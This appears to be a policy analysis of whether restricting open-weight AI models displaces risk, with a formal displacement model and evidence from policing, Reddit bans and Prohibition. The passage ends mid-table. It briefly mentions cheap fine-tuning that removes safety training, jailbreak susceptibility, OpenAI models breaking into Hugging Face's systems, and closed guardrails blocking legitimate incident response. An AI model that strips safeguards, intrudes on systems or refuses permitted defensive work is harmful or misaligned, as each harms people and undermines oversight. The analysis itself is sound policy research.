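# Does restricting open model weights displace risky development to less careful actors?

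## The argument about open weights, and how to test it

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, OpenAI, Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have published open-weight models. Other developers, including Anthropic, keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Policymakers disagree about whether developers should be free to publish the weights of their most capable models, because someone who downloads a model can use it to plan a cyberattack or to write medical notes, and the developer cannot see which.

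One objection to limiting open-weight releases is that limits move risk without removing it. If an American company stops publishing weights, users may turn to another supplier, perhaps one with weaker testing and safeguards, leaving the world no safer. Criminologists use the term displacement for activity that occurs elsewhere, in another form or by another actor because a restriction stopped it where it was. Researchers have measured displacement after police crackdowns, under alcohol prohibition, in drug enforcement and gun control, and with files that governments tried to keep out of circulation. In each case, one can ask how much of the suppressed activity others replaced, how soon, and whether the replacement did more harm. Asking the same questions about model weights first requires specifying the restriction, because people who argue about "restricting open weights" often mean quite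 different ones.

### What an open release is, and why nobody can recall it

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that it uses to turn an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places the ways of sharing a model on a scale from closed to open. Near the closed end, users reach the model only through an app or an interface (an API) that lets their own software send it requests. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own examples. With open weights, users have the file of weights itself. Most open-weight releases are not "open source" in the usual sense, because the developers withhold the training code and data. Some, like Meta's Llama models, also carry restrictive licences.

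Open weights have considerable benefits. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so published weights give universities, small companies and poorer countries a model they could not have made themselves. They can adapt it to a minority language or to legal drafting, and run it on their own machines without sending sensitive data to anyone.

Publishing the weights also ends the developer's control over the model. A company that hosts its model can watch for abuse, close an account or fix the model for every user at once. It can do none of this for a copy on someone else's computer. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models, can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues regard deletion as a significant barrier to casual misuse. A motivated person can still find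 a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere.

Releasing weights also weakens safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so anyone who downloads the model can leave them out. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but further training can undo them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on ten adversarial examples, for less than 20 US cents, compromised a model's safety training. That price was for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune, and the attack also worked on the open Llama 2. Closed models that customers can fine-tune therefore share this weakness, but a company that runs the fine-tuning itself can inspect the job and refuse it.

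Not every open release is dangerous. Policy should consider marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. A release adds little if an equally capable model is already on thousands of hard drives. Bengio and colleagues put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so an open release close to the frontier can add more risk than one that only matches earlier open models. They also warn that small increases accumulate. If each of ten successive releases raised the risk 5 percent above the previous level, the total would rise by 63 percent, even though no single increase would look alarming.

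### Four kinds of restriction

A ban on release stops a developer from publishing weights it has trained. *Policy Approaches*, an earlier survey of options by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, considered two milder restrictions. One was staged release, in which wider groups gain access as the developer learns about the risks. The other was a rule that officials must approve a model's licence before the weights are released. Neither Congress nor the administration had imposed such a rule on American developers by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would give the government power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make approval a condition of releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.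 Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. How far these powers would apply to downloadable models depends on the wording Congress adopts. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the Constitution, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections regardless.

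A ban on use applies to the companies or agencies that run a model rather than to its developer. American officials discussed one against Chinese models in the summer of 2026. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had neither banned these models from the commercial market nor responded to claims that their developers had copied American models by adding those developers to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. The pending proposals concern the government's own purchases. The China FIREWALL Act, which two representatives introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern", along with software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would do something similar for the Department of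 Defense, and it extends to derivatives that other developers make by fine-tuning or merging the listed models. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes a softer bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still asking lawmakers in December to preserve access to open weights.

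Takedowns remove copies of a model. A hosting platform's terms of service can allow it to delete models modified for harmful purposes, and the platform can apply those terms as easily to a foreign developer's weights as to an American's. This is private action, so it needs no new law.

Under mandatory testing, a developer could release the weights once the model had passed. The United States has a voluntary version, which began with an executive order that President Trump signed around the start of June 2026 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The White House finished the testing framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Developers give the authorities access to a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) 30 days before release.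 The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) points out that the framework covers only closed models. Six companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and some of them, including Meta and OpenAI, have also published open weights. These pledges are also voluntary, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Some states already require disclosure. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a House draft under which developers would publish transparency reports on or before deployment. These reports largely follow recent state laws.

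There has been no ban on American open releases, so nobody has observed what effect one would have. The case for or against a ban rests on argument and on evidence from other restrictions.

### The displacement argument, premise by premise

On 24 July 2026, twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Some officials were then considering restrictions on Chinese models in retaliation for alleged distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The signatories accept that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas".

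That last phrase is all the letter contains on displacement, and it concerns innovation. The signatories do not claim that developers overseas take less care. To get from their warning to a conclusion about risk, one needs four premises:

1. People who lose access to a model go on wanting one.
2. Suppliers outside the restriction can meet that demand.
3. Those suppliers provide more than they would have provided without the restriction.
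4. What they provide is harmful enough, per unit of use, to cancel the gain.

There is a good case that demand for open models would continue under restrictions. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* points out that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to train a frontier model, and that many cannot afford to depend on closed ones. They will build on open models from somewhere. Gomes makes the same point about poorer countries, citing a count of only 39 countries that host public cloud regions, of which only 30 offer the specialised chips that AI needs. But some opponents of restriction undercut this premise. Nearly 200 startups told the administration that they could not absorb the cost of frontier models if they lost Chinese open weights, and CEPA quotes one founder's forecast: "There'll be hundreds of companies that instantly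 die". If the forecast is right, some of the suppressed activity would end with those companies instead of moving to another supplier, so displacement would be incomplete.

Evidence of alternative supply is also easy to find. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, according to Just Security, and developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family. Gomes adds the example of DeepSeek, which published its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 despite American export controls that limited its access to chips. An article in Just Security on export controls for open models had similarly concluded that checking who downloads a model would destroy the core of open access and do little about foreign risks.

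The weak point in the argument is the step from "others can supply open models" to "others will supply more of them because of the restriction". The download figures show that an alternative exists, but they come from a market in which American developers were free to publish, so they don't show how Chinese developers would respond if American releases stopped. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) offers an analogy with electric cars: punitive US tariffs kept Chinese cars out, Americans paid more for less choice, and Chinese makers came to dominate markets elsewhere. But those makers might well have won the same markets without the tariffs. The analogy also fits a ban on using foreign models much better than a ban on publishing domestic ones.

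The Just Security and Brookings articles are mostly about the loss of American leadership. In their account, revenue, technical standards and influence would go to the country whose models everyone builds on. Whether cyberattacks become more likely is a separate question. Gomes does argue about safety. Where governments restrict access "without governed alternatives", meaning without some supervised way to get the same capability, Gomes expects unapproved use through informal channels, deeper dependence on foreign cloud companies, and a move to providers outside Western regulation. Activity would then leave places where an auditor could at least partly see it.

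The evidence Gomes gives for this is suggestive at best. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips. Both facts show that evasion occurs, but to measure displacement, one would also need to know how much use the workplace bans stopped, or how many chips export controls kept from their buyers. Gomes concludes only that restriction may reduce visibility "without proportionally reducing risk", so it may still reduce risk. Gomes also expects that supervised cloud access, paired with subsidies, would keep more of the activity where someone can audit it, so displacement depends partly on what a government offers alongside the restriction.

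### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic, which sells access to its closed Claude models, answered the letter on 27 July 2026. People had accused the company of wanting to ban open weights to protect its business. It said it had never advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. It agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, at least for some uses.

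Its main disagreement is over who gains from wide access. The signatories hold that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that openness lets more people find and fix flaws. They have at least one good example. When OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's investigators first turned to closed Claude models, whose guardrails blocked much of the work because it resembled an attack. Brookings recounts that they then made progress with a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anthropic thinks that, in general, wide access is at least as likely to favor attackers, and gives biology as its example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, whereas producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even if all goes well. Both claims can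 be true, each in its own field. The investigators' progress with an open-weight model is not evidence about pandemics, and Anthropic's biological case is a worry about future models. Anthropic wants tests before release to settle the matter.

Anthropic argues that open weights may carry more risk than closed ones, since guardrails are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw a release. But it says that banning American businesses from using them would not address the danger, because the people who plan attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The company prefers controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. It adds that testing would have to be global to work, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. This comes close to granting the displacement argument,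 because it implies that a testing rule in one country would not be enough.

Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic competes with free models, and NVIDIA sells the chips people run them on. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* makes an independent case for testing. It calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that this doesn't entitle them to an exemption from rules that reduce risk.

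### Development, distribution and use

"Displacement" can refer to development, distribution or use. Development moves when a laboratory elsewhere trains a model that it would not otherwise have trained. Distribution moves when weights appear on another host or from another publisher. Use moves when people run a different model. Use can move much faster than development, because a user can download a substitute in an afternoon, while a laboratory needs months of work and a great many chips to train a new frontier model.

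If an American company is barred from publishing weights, it may well keep training the same model and sell access to it, in which case no development has moved. People who would have downloaded the weights can pay for the hosted version, download a foreign model, keep using older weights or give up the project. A foreign model with poor safeguards may be more dangerous than the one it replaces, but the hosted version is probably less dangerous, since the company can monitor it. Critics of restriction rarely count the people who switch to the hosted version, although that switch is also a response to the rule.

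A US export restriction in June 2026 provides a small example of pressure on use. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government later reversed the decision, but foreign suppliers had already begun to court the customers. According to Lawfare, the Japanese company Sakana advertised frontier capability free of export-control risk. The advertising shows that rivals saw an opening, but not how many customers left, let alone whether anyone trained a new model in response.

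Foreign releases that would have happened without an American restriction are not displacement. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (Manhattan Institute, 2026) describes Chinese laboratories as already the global default for open weights, while American companies release open models voluntarily and irregularly. If a Chinese laboratory publishes a model in March as planned, an American restriction in January did not cause the release. The same reasoning applies to growth in use. Suppose 100 organisations use a certain Chinese model when the restriction begins and 160 use it a year later, but 130 would have used it by then without the restriction. The restriction displaced 30 users, although a simple before-and-after comparison would give 60.

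Existing foreign models therefore both lower the marginal risk of an American release and give users an alternative if the release does not happen. An argument can easily count them twice, once to show that the American model adds no danger and again to show that its absence creates some. If an equal model already circulates, withdrawing the American one changes little in either direction. Copies that people downloaded before a restriction also need separate treatment. Someone who keeps using an old copy has not switched to another model, so the restriction has failed to stop that activity rather than displaced it.

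### When displacement cancels a restriction

Let a restriction suppress an amount of activity Q, with expected harm h per unit. It removes harm of Q × h. Others then replace a fraction d of the activity, the displacement share, and each replacement unit does k times the harm of the unit it replaces. The number k is the hazard ratio. Replacement adds harm of d × Q × k × h, so

change in total risk = −Q × h × (1 − d × k).

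Total risk falls when d × k is below 1 and rises when it is above 1, so the break-even hazard ratio is 1/d. If others replace half of the activity, the replacement has to be more than twice as harmful as the original for the restriction to increase total risk. If they replace all of it, the restriction increases total risk whenever the replacement is more harmful than the original.

k depends on more than carelessness. A less capable replacement may do less harm per unit even if its safeguards are weaker. A difference in trained refusals between two open models also matters less than it seems to, because a determined attacker can remove the refusals from either. But Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data resists later tampering about ten times as effectively as defences added after training. The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests that found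 Chinese models far easier to jailbreak, or talk out of their guardrails, than American ones. That difference would raise k more for ordinary users than for experts.

The sign of the result depends on d and k, but its size also depends on Q × h, which reflects how dangerous the suppressed activity was. Anthropic's objection to a ban on business use concerns this factor. Such a ban suppresses a large amount of nearly harmless activity, so it has little effect on risk regardless of displacement.

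The replacement lag, L, is the time between the restriction and the arrival of an adequate substitute. If the activity would have run at a steady rate over a period T, and replacement starts only after L, the average displacement share is d × (T − L)/T, where d is the long-run share. With a long-run share of 0.67 and a lag of six months, the average over two years is 0.5. Just Security, on the critics' side, grants that export controls may buy time.

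Where nobody has measured d directly, it can be estimated for a small withdrawal of supply from three economic quantities. The first is s, the market share of suppliers outside the restriction. The second is Es, their supply elasticity, which is the percentage by which they raise output when the price or reward rises by one percent. The third is Ed, the demand elasticity, which is the percentage by which use falls when the price or effort rises by one percent, written as a positive number.

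Start with a market of size M and withdraw a small amount x from the restricted suppliers, whose remaining output the rule holds fixed. Scarcity raises the price by some small fraction p. Unrestricted suppliers, who provide s × M, respond with an extra s × M × Es × p. Users cut back by M × Ed × p. Together these two responses have to fill the gap:

x = s × M × Es × p + M × Ed × p.

The displacement share is the suppliers' extra output divided by x. M and p cancel, which leaves

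d = s × Es / (s × Es + Ed).

If s = 0.5, Es = 2 and Ed = 0.5, and the restriction withdraws 3 units from a market of 100, the price rises by 2 percent. Unrestricted suppliers, who had provided 50 units, add 4 percent, or 2 units, and users give up 1 unit. Others have replaced two of the three withdrawn units, so d is 0.67 and the break-even hazard ratio is 1.5. If the same suppliers respond less to price, with Es = 0.5, the price rises by 4 percent, they add only 1 unit, users give up 2, and d falls to 0.33. Each replacement unit would then have to be three times as harmful as a withdrawn unit to cancel the gain.

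| Unrestricted share (s) | Supply elasticity (Es) | Demand elasticity (Ed) | Displacement share (d) | Break-even hazard ratio (1/d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 3.0 |

These values are illustrative. A share of 0.5 is not far from China's 41 percent share of downloads, though downloads are a poor measure of dangerous use. Nobody has good estimates of the two elasticities for model weights. Because the file is free, the "price" to a user consists of computing, staff time and the loss of quality from settling for the second-best model. A developer's reward may be reputation, hosting revenue or official favour, and a laboratory that publishes for its own reasons may hardly respond when an American rival withdraws.

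Supply elasticity also differs among the three movements. Copying an existing file costs almost nothing, so the supply of models already in circulation is extremely elastic, and d for their everyday use may be close to 1. Training a new model takes scarce chips, money and skilled people, so d for training could be much lower. However elastic the supply, the formula never gives a share above 1. Anyone who claims that a restriction makes the world more dangerous by this route therefore has to show that the replacement is more harmful than the original, and by how much.

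## Crackdowns on crime locations and online forums

When police concentrate patrols on the streets with the most crime, offenders may move to nearby streets. Criminologists have tested for this many times, and no other field has measured displacement as often.

Criminologists distinguish six forms of displacement. A burglar who finds police on one street can go to another street (place), wait until the patrol leaves (time), choose houses with weaker locks (target), talk their way in instead of forcing doors (method), or switch to shoplifting (offence). If the police arrest the burglar, someone else may start burgling the same street (offender).

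Most policing studies check whether crime moved to another place, since police records give an address for each crime. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) includes a few studies that looked for other kinds of displacement. In Newark, New Jersey, researchers found more robbery during the hours when a patrol operation was not running, but less violence overall. A study of gun violence in St. Louis looked for a switch to assaults without guns and found none. In Washington, DC, a researcher followed a group of repeat offenders through a summer crackdown and saw little sign that they had moved elsewhere.

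### Measuring what moves

To detect whether crime has moved nearby, researchers count crimes in a buffer zone, often one or two blocks deep, around each treated area. They also need a control area with ordinary policing, because crime rises and falls for many other reasons.

Suppose crime falls from 100 offences to 60 on the treated streets, from 200 to 190 in the buffer, and by 10 percent in the control area. Without the crackdown, the expected counts are 90 offences on the treated streets and 180 in the buffer. The crackdown therefore suppressed 30 offences, and 10 of them reappeared in the buffer. The displacement share d is 10/30, or 0.33, even though crime in the buffer fell. Criminologists call the same ratio, with a minus sign in front, the weighted displacement quotient. Researchers used it in Camden, New Jersey, after seven weeks of extra patrols and found that vehicle crime had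 moved to nearby blocks.

They also found that violence, burglary and drug crime had fallen on those blocks, where the police had added no patrols. This is a diffusion of benefits, and it makes d negative. In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, Clarke and Weisburd argued that researchers had overlooked it because they were preoccupied with displacement. They suggested that offenders avoid a wider area than the police are watching because they don't know how far the extra risk extends. Offenders may also overestimate how much less rewarding the crime has become.

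### Reviews of the evidence, and a study in Jersey City

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means changing a place to make crime there harder or riskier, for example with better locks or lighting. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 allowed some check for displacement or diffusion, for a total of 574 checks. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the checks and diffusion in 27 percent.

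The 26 percent is the share of checks that two reviewers coded as consistent with displacement. A check counted the same whether two crimes had moved or two hundred, so the figure is not a displacement share. Many checks also came from the same evaluation. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, advises readers to treat the numbers as a general guide only. Its summary of the wider research is more useful for estimating d. The Center reports that where displacement occurs, it tends to be smaller than the gain, so d usually lies between 0 and 1 in those cases.

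David Weisburd and colleagues published a study in 2006 that was designed to look for displacement in Jersey City, New Jersey. Police cracked down for six months on one area known for prostitution and another known for drug dealing. The researchers recorded activity in each area and the surrounding one and two blocks over nine months, and adjusted for citywide trends. Prostitution fell by 45 percent in its target area, and drug activity fell by 58 percent in the other. Activity in the surrounding blocks fell too, and interviews with arrested offenders supported the conclusion that they had not simply moved to nearby blocks.

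That is good evidence about two places. The researchers had planned to include a third, a burglary hot spot, but dropped it because the police did too little there. This is unfortunate because later evidence suggests that property crime is the most likely to move elsewhere.

A much broader review by Braga and colleagues covers 65 studies published up to 2017, 51 of them from the United States, with 78 tests of hot-spot policing. Crime fell noticeably in the treated places in 62 of the tests. Researchers measured displacement or diffusion in 46 tests, and diffusion was more common overall. Results still varied considerably. In Philadelphia, foot patrols at 60 violent hot spots cut street violence by 23 percent compared with 60 others. Some violence moved nearby, though less than the patrols had prevented. After a terrorist attack in Buenos Aires, police guarded 37 blocks with Jewish centres.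 Car theft on those blocks fell by 75 percent, with no sign of displacement one or two blocks away.

According to Braga and Weisburd (2020), a committee of the US National Research Council also concluded that hot-spot policing reduces crime without simply displacing it. This agreement is not fully independent, because Weisburd co-edited the committee's report and he and Braga had both run several of the underlying studies.

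### Bogotá's much larger experiment

The review by Braga and colleagues includes an early version of one study that points the other way. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019), in *Place-based interventions at scale*, worked with the city of Bogotá on an experiment covering 1,919 street segments, each running from one intersection to the next. For eight months in 2016, police increased their patrols on 756 randomly chosen segments from about 92 minutes a day to 169. The city also assigned 201 segments, including 75 of those with extra patrols, to receive street cleaning and better lighting. The researchers had the locations of reported crimes on all of the city's 136,984 streets, so they could measure crime well beyond the next block.

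They estimate that the treated segments had about 100 fewer reported crimes than they would otherwise have had, and that streets within 250 metres had about 914 more. That is a net increase of 813 crimes, or 2 percent of the city's total. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 583 to a rise of 1,720, so there may have been no increase, but the experiment rules out a large reduction. In the journal version, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) put the largest plausible fall in total crime at 2 percent.

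Dividing 914 by 100 gives a displacement share of about 9, but that figure is unreliable because both numbers are uncertain and the 100 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The figure also depends on the method. When the researchers counted the treated streets nearby, instead of checking only whether there were any, the estimated spillover from policing became slightly negative.

Two simpler explanations for the rise in nearby crime, reduced policing of other streets and increased reporting, have little support. The extra patrols reduced patrol time on each of the other streets by only about a minute a day. A survey of some 24,000 residents found no sign that people on treated streets had become more willing to report crimes.

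The kinds of crime matter more than the total. Across the city, property crimes rose by an estimated 990 and violent crimes fell by an estimated 177, including 60 fewer homicides and sexual assaults. Neither change is statistically significant alone, but the difference between them is significant at the 10 percent level. Taking the estimates at face value and ignoring the other violent crimes, total harm fell if a homicide or sexual assault does more harm than about 17 property crimes, as most people would say it does. A restriction can therefore raise the number of offences and still reduce harm, which is why the d × k rule needs both terms.

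### Why small studies can miss displacement

Patrols accounted for 872 of the 914 extra crimes. Those 872 were spread over 52,095 streets, or about one per 60 streets in eight months, which is too few for any resident or police commander to notice.

A typical study would not detect displacement at Bogotá's rate either. The median hot-spot study has fewer than 30 treated places. In a study with 30, each surrounded by a buffer of 25 streets, that rate would add about 13 crimes across the 750 buffer streets. Those streets would have had about 220 crimes anyway at the city's average crime rate, and a count of that size commonly varies by 15 in either direction by chance. The researchers would report no significant displacement, although the 13 extra crimes could easily outweigh the reduction in crime on the 30 patrolled streets.

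Pooling many small studies helps, but only if their buffers are wide enough. If an offender moves three blocks away, a study with a two-block buffer misses the crimes committed there. If the offender moves into the control area, crime there rises and the crackdown looks more effective than it was. Some studies also measured the surrounding streets only after the extra patrols had ended. Bogotá's design reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. Its comparison streets were those more than 250 metres from any treated street, so it would miss displacement that spread evenly across the city.

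Statistical errors can also exaggerate displacement. Neighbouring streets tend to have the same exposure to patrols, so thousands of streets may provide only as much information as a few dozen independent areas. Blattman and colleagues found that if they had ignored this, their estimates of displacement would have been much larger and highly significant. They suspect similar mistakes explain why some small studies report very precise spillovers in either direction.

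The Bogotá experiment weakens confidence that diffusion is the normal result, but it does not overturn the earlier reviews. Many of the treated streets were not hot spots in the American sense, and the extra patrols had only a weak direct effect. The average diffusion of benefits in an earlier review by Braga and others also falls just inside the experiment's 90 percent confidence interval. For violent crime, a d near or below zero is consistent with both the experiment and the earlier reviews, though d could be considerably higher for property crime.

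### When Reddit closed a forum

Forum bans resemble restrictions on model weights more closely than police patrols do, because users can move to a new forum in minutes and its host can be anywhere. In 2015 Reddit, a discussion site made up of user-run communities, banned five of them for breaking its rules on harassment. A 2017 study by Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that users who stayed on Reddit drastically reduced their hate speech, and that attempts to set up replacement communities there mostly failed. For the users who stayed, the activity that replaced the banned communities was therefore less harmful.

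But some users left for other sites, which these data did not cover. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two communities that left Reddit for websites of their own. One was r/The_Donald, a pro-Trump subreddit where, in February 2020, Reddit stopped most users from posting. The other was r/Incels, a forum for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, which Reddit banned in November 2017. The researchers collected posts and comments from 120 days before each measure to 120 days after it.

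If activity would otherwise have stayed level, dividing the later figure by the earlier one gives a rough estimate of d for the move to the new site.

| Community | Measure | Before, on Reddit | After, on own site | Approximate d | Break-even hazard ratio (1/d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The_Donald | Users | 80,002 | 38,510 | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| The_Donald | Posts and comments | 2,954,705 | 2,670,797 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
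| Incels | Users | 18,088 | 2,270 | 0.13 | 8.0 |
| Incels | Posts and comments | 358,053 | 410,903 | 1.15 | 0.9 |

Displacement was clearly partial when measured by users, but when measured by posts it was nearly complete for The_Donald and more than complete for Incels. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, however, found a significant fall in posting in both cases, using methods that include a test for a break in daily activity at the time of the move. Both results can be true if posting dropped at first and then grew, but the totals cannot show how much of that growth the ban caused.

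The best measure depends on the harm. If the main worry is recruitment, the number of users matters most, and the researchers also found that fewer newcomers joined after the move. If the worry is the volume of abuse, posts are the better measure. If it is violence by a very small number of members, neither measure is much use.

The researchers measured toxicity separately, with software that scores the language of posts and with word lists tailored to each community. Users in The_Donald's community became more toxic and more hostile towards the groups they fixated on, such as Democrats and leftists. Their use of "we" and "they" also suggested a stronger division between insiders and outsiders. For Incels, most changes were not statistically significant. So k was probably above 1 for The_Donald, but there is no clear evidence either way for Incels. These measurements don't give a precise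 k, because a post that scores twice as high for toxicity does not necessarily do twice the harm.

Both communities had replacement sites almost as soon as Reddit banned them. Moderators of r/The_Donald had created a backup site in 2019, after Reddit "quarantined" the subreddit by hiding it from search results and warning visitors about it. They advertised the new site at the top of the old forum for months. The Incels site opened when Reddit banned that community, two weeks after quarantining it, and members organised the move through private chat channels. The quarantines had given both communities time to prepare.

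These two cases probably overstate how well banned forums usually survive. The researchers chose these forums partly because their leaders had backed a move to a public website, where outsiders could count the posts. A community that fell apart would not have qualified. But the table leaves out members who went to private channels or other subreddits, so the total displacement from these two bans may have been higher than it shows.

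### Why displacement was usually partial

Even a little effort deters people from moving. Registering on a new website takes almost no effort, yet the new Incels site had only an eighth as many users as the subreddit. A street offender has more to lose by moving, since another neighbourhood may have fewer targets or unfamiliar risks.

Many offenders are also opportunists. Blattman and colleagues suggest that fights and assaults often come from a passing emotion, so if a patrol prevents one, the offender has no reason to commit it later somewhere else. A thief stopped on one street still needs money and can steal on another. The difference between violent and property crime in Bogotá fits this explanation, as does an experiment in India in which drunk drivers avoided checkpoints by taking other routes. Drug trafficking, which has an even more durable motive, also moved in response to enforcement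 in Mexico. A laboratory that publishes weights as part of its business strategy has a durable motive too, whereas someone who downloads a model out of curiosity may not bother to find another.

The people who do move tend to be the committed ones. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched usernames across Reddit and the new forums and found that the people who moved had already been unusually active, and that they posted less after the move. The average user still posted far more on the new forums than the average user had on Reddit, about nine times as much in the case of Incels, mostly because casual users dropped out.

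Such a filter raises k without increasing total harm. Suppose a tenth of a forum's users cause 60 percent of its harm, and after a ban only they move to another forum and carry on as before. Then d is 0.1 and k is 6, so d × k is 0.6 and total harm has fallen by 40 percent. Total harm rises only if the people who move behave worse than before or attract others who would otherwise have stayed out.

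## Alcohol prohibition in the United States, 1920–1933

From January 1920, the Eighteenth Amendment banned the manufacture, sale, transport, import and export of intoxicating liquor as a beverage in the United States. The Volstead Act, which put the ban into effect, set the limit at 0.5 percent alcohol, so it covered beer and wine as well as spirits. Federal law did not forbid drinking or possession, although some states and cities restricted them (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020, *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*). A ban on publishing model weights would similarly bind developers and not users.

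Some production stayed legal. Doctors could prescribe liquor, factories could buy industrial alcohol, and breweries could make "near beer" by brewing beer and removing most of the alcohol. Bootleggers diverted much of this supply to ordinary drinkers. Smugglers, illegal distillers and home brewers provided the rest.

### Estimating consumption without sales records

Nobody kept records of illegal sales, so economists estimate how much Americans drank mostly from deaths from cirrhosis (scarring of the liver, caused mainly by alcohol), deaths from alcoholism, and arrests for drunkenness. Each measure can mislead. Cirrhosis usually takes years to develop and kills few people under 35, so it is a poor guide to how much young or moderate drinkers drank. Deaths from alcoholism can rise because people drink more or because their drink is more poisonous. Arrests depend partly on how strictly the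 police enforce the law.

In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), Miron and Zwiebel use statistics on mortality, mental health and crime to estimate how much people drank. They estimate that consumption fell at first to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level, rose to 60 or 70 percent over the next several years, and changed little immediately after repeal.

Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, asked how much of the low cirrhosis rate under Prohibition was caused by the federal ban. The cirrhosis death rate averaged 7.3 per 100,000 people during Prohibition, against 11.5 in the other years from 1900 to 1997. But the rate had been falling since 1908 and had nearly reached its low point by 1919. Earlier writers who credited Prohibition with cutting cirrhosis by almost half had compared a year such as 1915 with one such as 1925, so their estimate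 included declines from before the federal ban. State bans don't explain the early fall, because the steepest drops came in states without one, including New York and Pennsylvania. Dills and Miron suggest that lower immigration, the war and the 1918 influenza epidemic may have contributed.

To isolate the effect of the federal ban, Dills and Miron modelled each state's cirrhosis rate using its rate the year before, state and federal prohibition, alcohol taxes, income and the age of the population. They also included the British cirrhosis rate as a stand-in for changing attitudes to drink. They then simulated the Prohibition years without the ban. Across all versions of the model, actual cirrhosis was on average 12.6 percent below the simulated level, and they estimated that the ban reduced cirrhosis by 10 to 20 percent. Estimates from individual versions ranged from a 31 percent reduction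 to a 21 percent increase.

The two papers use different baselines. Miron and Zwiebel compare consumption with its level before Prohibition, so their figure includes anything else that had reduced drinking by 1920. Dills and Miron credit the amendment only with what happened after the early decline. Congress had already restricted alcohol during the war, stopping the distilling of foodstuffs in 1917 and closing the breweries in 1918. Dills and Miron doubt that these measures did much, but someone who counts them as part of Prohibition could credit it with a reduction of more than 10 to 20 percent.

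Cirrhosis also changes proportionally less than drinking does. Dills and Miron estimate that a 10 percent fall in consumption lowers cirrhosis deaths by 4 to 7 percent. If so, a 10 to 20 percent fall in cirrhosis implies that drinking fell by between 14 and 50 percent, a range that includes Miron and Zwiebel's figure for the later years.

The ban ended nearly all ordinary legal sales, so the consumption that remained roughly measures the displacement share, d. The table also includes Warburton's (1932) estimate, from *The Economic Results of Prohibition*, that purchases fell by about 20 percent between 1911–14 and 1927–30.

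| Estimate | Fall in consumption | Approximate d | Break-even hazard ratio (1/d) |
|---|---|---|---|
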